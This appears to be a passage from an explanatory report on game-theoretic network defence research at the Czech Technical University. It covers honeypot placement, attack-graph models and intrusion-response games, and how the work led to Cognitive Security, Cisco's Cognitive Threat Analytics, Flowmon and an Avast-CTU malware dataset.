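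A slightly different split, inspecting 86% and 68%, uses 5.98 units and gives every attack a negative expected payoff. A rational attacker would then stay away and the defender would lose nothing, so the published solution is not optimal by the paper's formulas.

Exact solutions also take too long to compute on large networks. Vaněk and colleagues developed GRANDE, an algorithm that repeatedly finds the attacker's best reply and adds a little inspection where it helps most. It handled 20 sources and 4 targets in seconds, and a network with 2,000 nodes, 200 sources and 20 targets in about 50 hours. When it added inspection in steps of 1%, its average error was below 10% of the total value of the targets. The team could measure the error only on networks with two sources and two targets, so the error on large networks is unknown.

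### What a honeypot should look like

An obvious honeypot may fool only careless attackers. *Game Theoretic Model of Strategic Honeypot Selection in Computer Networks* (Píbil, Lisý and colleagues, 2012), the published version of the honeypot paper with Kiekintveld, examines how valuable a honeypot should appear. In its zero-sum game, chance sets the values of the real servers, and the defender adds honeypots and chooses their apparent values. The attacker sees all the values, but not which machines are real, and attacks one. The attacker gains the machine's value if it is real and nothing if it is a honeypot.

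The smallest example has one real server, worth 1 or 2 with equal probability, and one honeypot. Without the honeypot, the attacker gains 1.5 on average. Suppose the defender always makes the honeypot look like a server worth 2. A naive attacker, who always picks the machine that looks most valuable, picks the honeypot and gains nothing when the real server is worth 1. When the real server is worth 2, the machines look identical, so the attacker has a 1/2 chance of picking it and an expected gain of 2 × 1/2 = 1. The attacker's average gain across both cases is therefore 0.5.

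But an attacker who knows the defender's strategy does better. If the values are 1 and 2, this attacker knows the 2 is fake and takes the 1. If both are 2, the attacker guesses and gains 1 on average. The average gain overall is therefore 1.

The defender can reduce this loss to 0.75 by always copying the real server's value. The attacker then has to guess, and gains 0.5 on average when the server is worth 1 and 1 when it is worth 2. No strategy guarantees the defender a lower loss. Some random strategies do equally well, such as always showing a 2 beside a real 1 and showing a 1 beside a real 2 half the time.

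With five real servers worth 1 to 4 and up to five honeypots, the equilibrium strategy was clearly better than giving the honeypots random values or always giving them the highest value. A second honeypot added almost nothing when the highest value was always used. Under the equilibrium strategy, honeypots rarely imitated the least valuable servers, but they were given lower values more often as their number grew.

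In a second version, the attacker could test machines three times before attacking. Each test correctly identified a real server 90% of the time and a honeypot 70% of the time. If a machine is equally likely to be a real server or a honeypot, a "real" result raises the probability that it is real to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.3) = 75%. The defender then did best by imitating the most valuable servers more often. The time needed for an exact solution grows exponentially with the number of machines, which limits the method to small networks.

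### Honeypots on attack graphs

A real attacker often has to compromise several machines to reach the target. Durkota and colleagues represented the possible routes as an attack graph, which shows what each action requires and what it makes possible. Software can generate such graphs from a network scan and a database of known vulnerabilities. This partly answers the objection that someone must list every plan, although the graph still omits unknown vulnerabilities.

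The game starts with a randomly chosen network. The defender adds honeypots that copy existing types of computer, and the attacker sees the resulting network and chooses the best sequence of attacks. Each attack has a cost and a probability of success. The attacker gains the value of captured machines and incurs a penalty for touching a honeypot. The defender pays for the honeypots and bears any losses, so the game is not zero-sum.

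The team tested the model on the simplified network of a TV company from a Swedish defence exercise. The attacker did not know whether the network contained a type of PC called adtv. With three honeypots, the defender's best strategy was to make one a copy of adtv 75% of the time. The attacker then saw two such machines and attacked one, despite a 50% chance of hitting the honeypot. The rest of the time, the attacker saw only the real adtv and avoided it, because across all the networks the attacker considered possible, a lone adtv had a 65% chance of being a honeypot.

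In a second study, 45 people devised strategies for a simpler network. They included malware seminar participants, members of a university research group and security company staff. The table shows the defender's average loss.

| Defence | Against the best possible attack | Against the average human attack |
|---|---|---|
| Game-theoretic optimum | 207 | 189 |
| Respondents' strategies | 285 | 167 |
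| Uniform random placement | 317 | 162 |
| Best reply to human attackers | 302 | 111 |

The game-theoretic defence was best against a perfect attacker, but it did worse than random placement against people because it protects against moves that people seldom make. A defence designed for human attackers cut the loss to 111, but a perfect attacker could exploit it. Durkota and colleagues suggest starting with the defence designed for the average human attacker and switching to the game-theoretic one as attackers learn. That seems sensible, though a defender may not notice in time that attackers have learned. The human results also come from 45 respondents in a simplified game, so they are only a rough guide to real attackers.

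*Game Theoretic Optimization of Detecting Malicious Behavior*, also from the Czech Technical University, models attackers who do not always choose the best option. In a fraud detection test at O2 Czech Republic, its method matched the original classifier's performance on new data and made detection more robust if the attacker behaved as the model assumed.

Durkota, whose thesis Pěchouček supervised, extended the approach to data theft in *Game Theoretic Approach to Security Configuration Problems* (2018). In the model, the defender limits how much data each computer may upload, and the attacker chooses how much to steal at each step. Durkota tested the model on 12 weeks of data from 5,864 Google Drive users at a large company.

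### More recent approaches

In *Learning Near-Optimal Intrusion Responses Against Dynamic Attackers*, Hammar and Stadler (2023) kept the adapting opponent but had the defender decide when to act on alerts. Their program learns by repeatedly playing both sides. They proved that the best strategies use thresholds, so the defender acts once an intrusion seems likely enough. Unlike the 2012 plan recognition game, theirs penalizes the defender for acting when there is no attack. They also tested the learned strategies on an emulated computer network. However, the attacker adapts only the timing and follows a fixed sequence of actions during the intrusion.

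Bernardini, Fagnani and Franco (2025), in *Speed vs Accuracy in Goal Recognition for Time-Sensitive Applications*, cite the game by Lisý and colleagues but object that it needs an explicit library of plans. In their own zero-sum game, an attacker moves through a graph towards one of several targets, and the defender must decide when to commit to protecting one. Suppose an early guess is right 60% of the time, and a right guess leaves an 80% chance of protecting the target. The defender then succeeds 48% of the time. If waiting raises accuracy to 90% but cuts the chance of protection to 40%, the success rate falls to 36%.

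Bernardini and colleagues compute strategies by having each side repeatedly reply to the other's past play, a method that converges to a Nash equilibrium. In their experiments, the resulting strategies outperformed less flexible ones. Their model still assumes that both players know the set of possible paths. It also lets the defender observe the attacker's movements perfectly, whereas the defender in the 2012 game had to work from unreliable reports.

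## How did the research lead to commercial products?

Rehák and Pěchouček founded Cognitive Security to sell network monitoring software based on the group's research. Cisco bought the company in 2013 and turned its technology into a cloud service, Cognitive Threat Analytics. The service kept CAMNEP's basic approach of looking for anomalies and combining several detectors. It is much less clear how much of the game theory the service used.

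### From the university to a company

Rehák was the founder and chief executive. According to Cisco's online profile *Martin Rehak*, the aim was to develop a commercial technology from his team's research at the Czech Technical University (CTU). Pěchouček's curriculum vitae lists him as co-founder, board member and "CSO" (possibly chief scientific officer or chief strategy officer) from 2009 to 2013.

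The company and the research project overlapped. In the slides for their 2009 talk on self-adjustment, Rehák and colleagues list Rehák and Pěchouček under both the university and Cognitive Security, and Grill, Stiborek and Bartoš under the university only. The US Army was still funding the research at the time.

One of the slides contains a good sales argument. For every two correct alarms, individual detection methods raised 300 false ones. Averaging the anomaly ratings reduced the false alarms to 58, the trust model reduced them to 15, and the self-adjustment reduced them to 5. An analyst would have to check seven alarms instead of 302 to find the same two attacks. The slide does not define "alarm", so these figures are only a rough guide.

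In the same talk, the group reported that tuning the system to a particular threat changed the trustfulness scores as intended, but that the effect on the events extracted for the operator was "so far inconclusive".

Cognitive Security licensed research results from the university, according to Pěchouček's answers to questions from the university community when he was running for rector (*Odpovědi Michal Pěchoučka na otázky z akademické obce*, 2025). He does not specify the results or the terms, but a licence is good evidence that the company used the university's research as well as hiring its people.

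Venture capital paid for some of the development. Tech.eu's database entry *Cisco Completes its Acquisition of Cognitive Security* (2026) records a single funding round of €1.0 million in April 2011, without naming an investor. That is a modest sum for a company with 28 employees two years later, so it probably had other income too.

### The sale to Cisco

Cisco announced in January 2013 that it intended to buy the company and completed the purchase on 25 February. Neither notice gives a price. The employees joined Cisco's Security Technology Group.

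Cisco explained its interest with the example of an employee whose personal laptop or phone picks up malware outside the office. When the employee brings the device to work, the malware is already behind the firewall, which mainly protects the edge of the network. Software that models normal behaviour inside the network can still detect the device if it behaves unusually, and CAMNEP had a similar purpose.

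The collaboration with the university continued after the sale. In September 2013, Cisco (2013) announced a five-year programme under which university researchers could apply for a total of nearly €500,000, a small amount for a company of Cisco's size. The initial topics included machine learning and game theory for security, and two students had already begun internships at Cisco's headquarters in California.

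Pěchouček spoke for Cisco in the announcement as its director of engineering and threat defence. He was also a professor at the university that would receive the money. He founded Cisco's research and development centre in Prague, directed it until 2016, and later worked as a strategist in the office of Cisco's chief technology officer for security.

### What the products kept from the research

The table compares CAMNEP with the public descriptions of the commercial products.

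| Part of the system | CAMNEP | Cognitive Security and Cisco |
|---|---|---|
| Input | NetFlow records | Flow records at first, later traffic through web gateways |
| Several detectors | Averaged the scores of its detection agents | Combined several classifiers and anomaly scores |
| Trust model | Smoothed scores across similar flows | Not mentioned in the product announcements |
| Self-adjustment | Tested averaging rules with challenges | Learned and adapted, by an unspecified method |
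| Game theory | Chose settings against an informed attacker | Named as an ingredient, without technical details |

The first two rows have the best support. Converge Digest's *Cisco to Acquire Cognitive Security for Behavioral Analytics* (2013), a trade press report, describes products that analysed NetFlow and IPFIX, an internet standard for flow records. It lists their techniques as statistical analysis, agent-based computing, ensemble classification (combining several classifiers) and game theory. The list closely matches the group's research, but a short news item may repeat the company's marketing.

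Rehák gave stronger evidence in Cisco's *Cognitive Threat Analytics*, a blog post from September 2015. He wrote that the team had deliberately hidden the product's machine learning, statistics and game theory "under the hood" to make it easy to use. The team had also been designing and publishing game-theoretic methods for a system to adapt itself and become more robust. This suggests that the game models influenced the engineers. But Rehák did not say which game they used or what it was used to decide, and he left the subject for a later post. The max-min rule from 2011 would have been the easiest to use in a product, but this is a guess.

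Rehák also argued that security companies should publish more. Customers cannot judge a product from phrases such as "advanced machine learning", and he thought that the foundations of a detector should not depend on secrecy. He compared this with cryptography, where experts came to accept that a good cipher must stay secure even if the enemy knows how it works. The group's game models make a similar assumption about attackers. However, Rehák thought it would be unwise to disclose the whole system.

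As a first step, he pointed readers to two papers by Karel Bartoš, Vojtěch Franc and Michal Sofka on programs that learn to detect malicious traffic. He described this as one of many methods in the product. This is specific evidence that the product used research, but the research concerns machine learning rather than game theory.

### From flow records to encrypted web traffic

Cisco launched Cognitive Threat Analytics in 2014 as an optional addition to Cloud Web Security, its service for protecting companies' web traffic. Cisco credited the algorithms to a group of scientists and engineers led by Rehák and Pěchouček. The software analysed traffic passing through a web gateway, a system between a company's users and the internet. It modelled normal activity from the behaviour of each user and of wider groups, then investigated deviations.

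This was a narrower view than CAMNEP's in one respect, because a web gateway does not handle all the traffic between computers inside a network. But gateways can record details that NetFlow lacks, such as the web address a user requested. The product could also draw on data from many organisations. Cisco's product sheet *Cognitive Threat Analytics at a glance* describes how the product combined internet-wide statistics with anomaly scores for individual computers. A computer might start contacting a server that nobody else in its company uses, but the connection is probably harmless if thousands of other companies use that server for software updates. CAMNEP lacked this information because it monitored a single network.

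Cisco claimed that the service could cut the time to discover a threat from weeks or months to minutes or hours. In 2015, Rehák wrote that his team was finding tens of thousands of malware infections a day. Neither statement included a rate of false positives or missed infections, so they do not show whether the product was more accurate than CAMNEP.

According to the product sheet, Cisco's software could also detect command-and-control traffic, the messages an attacker uses to direct infected computers. It could do this in encrypted web connections without decrypting them. For example, if a computer contacts an unfamiliar server every ten minutes, day and night, and sends about the same amount of data each time, it may be checking for instructions.

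In January 2018, Rehák and Blake Anderson published a post on behalf of Cisco's Cognitive and Encrypted Traffic Analytics teams about finding malware in encrypted traffic. The work continued CAMNEP's approach of judging traffic without reading messages, although the published descriptions do not show that the two systems shared algorithms. Cisco later used the name Cognitive Intelligence, as in *Cognitive Intelligence Empowering Security Analysts Defeating Polymorphic Malware*. It is unclear what remained of the technology in Cisco's products by 2026.

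### The Flowmon probes

A second commercial route began in Brno before CAMNEP. CESNET, the association that runs the Czech academic network, developed the Flowmon traffic probe in its Liberouter project. According to the Slovak publication TTB (2021), the probe could monitor 10 gigabits per second without losing a packet, a unique result for 2005. The project's evaluators recommended selling it. CESNET's team first tried to license the technology to an established manufacturer. When that failed, people from Masaryk University and Brno University of Technology founded INVEA-TECH in 2007, with a licence from CESNET.

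At the time, network operators mainly used flow records for capacity planning, billing and day-to-day operations. Flowmon's chief technology officer recalled that the idea of using them for security took shape in 2006, when the universities in Prague and Brno proposed CAMNEP to the US Army. TTB also links a second company, AdvaICT, to the Masaryk University team that worked on CAMNEP. The project therefore influenced businesses in Brno as well as Prague, but the probe did not come from Pěchouček's research.

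INVEA-TECH split into Flowmon Networks and Netcope Technologies in 2015, according to Liberouter's *INVEA-TECH*. Both universities had received a stake in INVEA-TECH, so they benefited when the American firm Kemp bought Flowmon Networks about thirteen years after its founding. e-INFRA CZ's *The American company Kemp buys a Brno University of Technology spin-off* calls this the first successful sale of a technology spin-off from Brno University of Technology. The American software company Progress has owned Flowmon since November 2021.

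### Pěchouček at Avast and Gen

Pěchouček became chief technology officer of Avast, a Czech maker of antivirus software, on 1 September 2019. He stepped down as head of the computer science department but remained a professor and continued to run the AI Center, according to CTU's *Michal Pěchouček to become the CTO of Avast*. Three other AI scientists moved to Avast with him and kept one day a week for teaching and advising doctoral students. He had already been the main force behind an Avast chair of cybersecurity at the university, and in 2019 he set up a joint laboratory with Avast's money.

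The American company NortonLifeLock took over Avast in 2022 and became Gen Digital. Pěchouček was chief technology officer of the combined company until 2024. Gen's undated profile, *Michal Pechoucek*, still gives him that title, but *Rector's Collegium*, from the Czech Technical University in Prague (CTU), lists the job in the past tense and names him as the university's rector. In a July 2026 interview republished by CTU, he said he had come to believe that educating people would do more for society's resilience than relying on technology.

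The partnership's clearest research product is a collection of malware reports that Bošanský and colleagues presented in *Avast-CTU Public CAPE Dataset* (2022). They ran malicious programs in a sandbox at the university in July and August 2021 and recorded what each one did. Some malware behaves differently if it detects a test environment, so they made their twelve virtual computers look like ordinary personal machines, with Microsoft Office, Chrome, Spotify and a private encryption key.

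The dataset contains 48,976 reports on ten families of malware. Most of the samples first appeared between 2017 and 2019, so researchers can test whether a detector trained on older malware still recognises newer versions. However, the samples were not run until 2021. Some of the attackers' servers had presumably gone offline by then, so the programs may not have behaved as they did in real attacks.

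Other researchers used the data in *BEACON* (2025), which applied language models and deep learning to sort the reports into malware families. Some full reports exceed 800 megabytes and include matches with known malware signatures, which could reveal the family. *BEACON* therefore used a reduced version without these matches. The families are also uneven in size, so a program that always chose Emotet, one of the families, would be right about 29% of the time.

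This work differs from CAMNEP because the reports describe what a program does on a computer instead of how traffic moves through a network. There is no clear evidence that Avast used CAMNEP or the group's game models in its products. People, money and data moved between Avast and the university, whereas Cognitive Security had a licence for the university's results and Cisco publicly credited the group's algorithms.

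As rector, Pěchouček wants the university to commercialise more of its research. In *Zakladatelé místo zaměstnanců. Pěchouček mění ČVUT ve startupovou líheň*, Mareš (2026) contrasts his support for start-ups with academics' traditional fear of too much business influence. In his 2025 answers, Pěchouček called the number of licences and the income from them the most important measure of applied research, ahead of research that companies commission. He did not say how much the university had earned from its licence to Cognitive Security.
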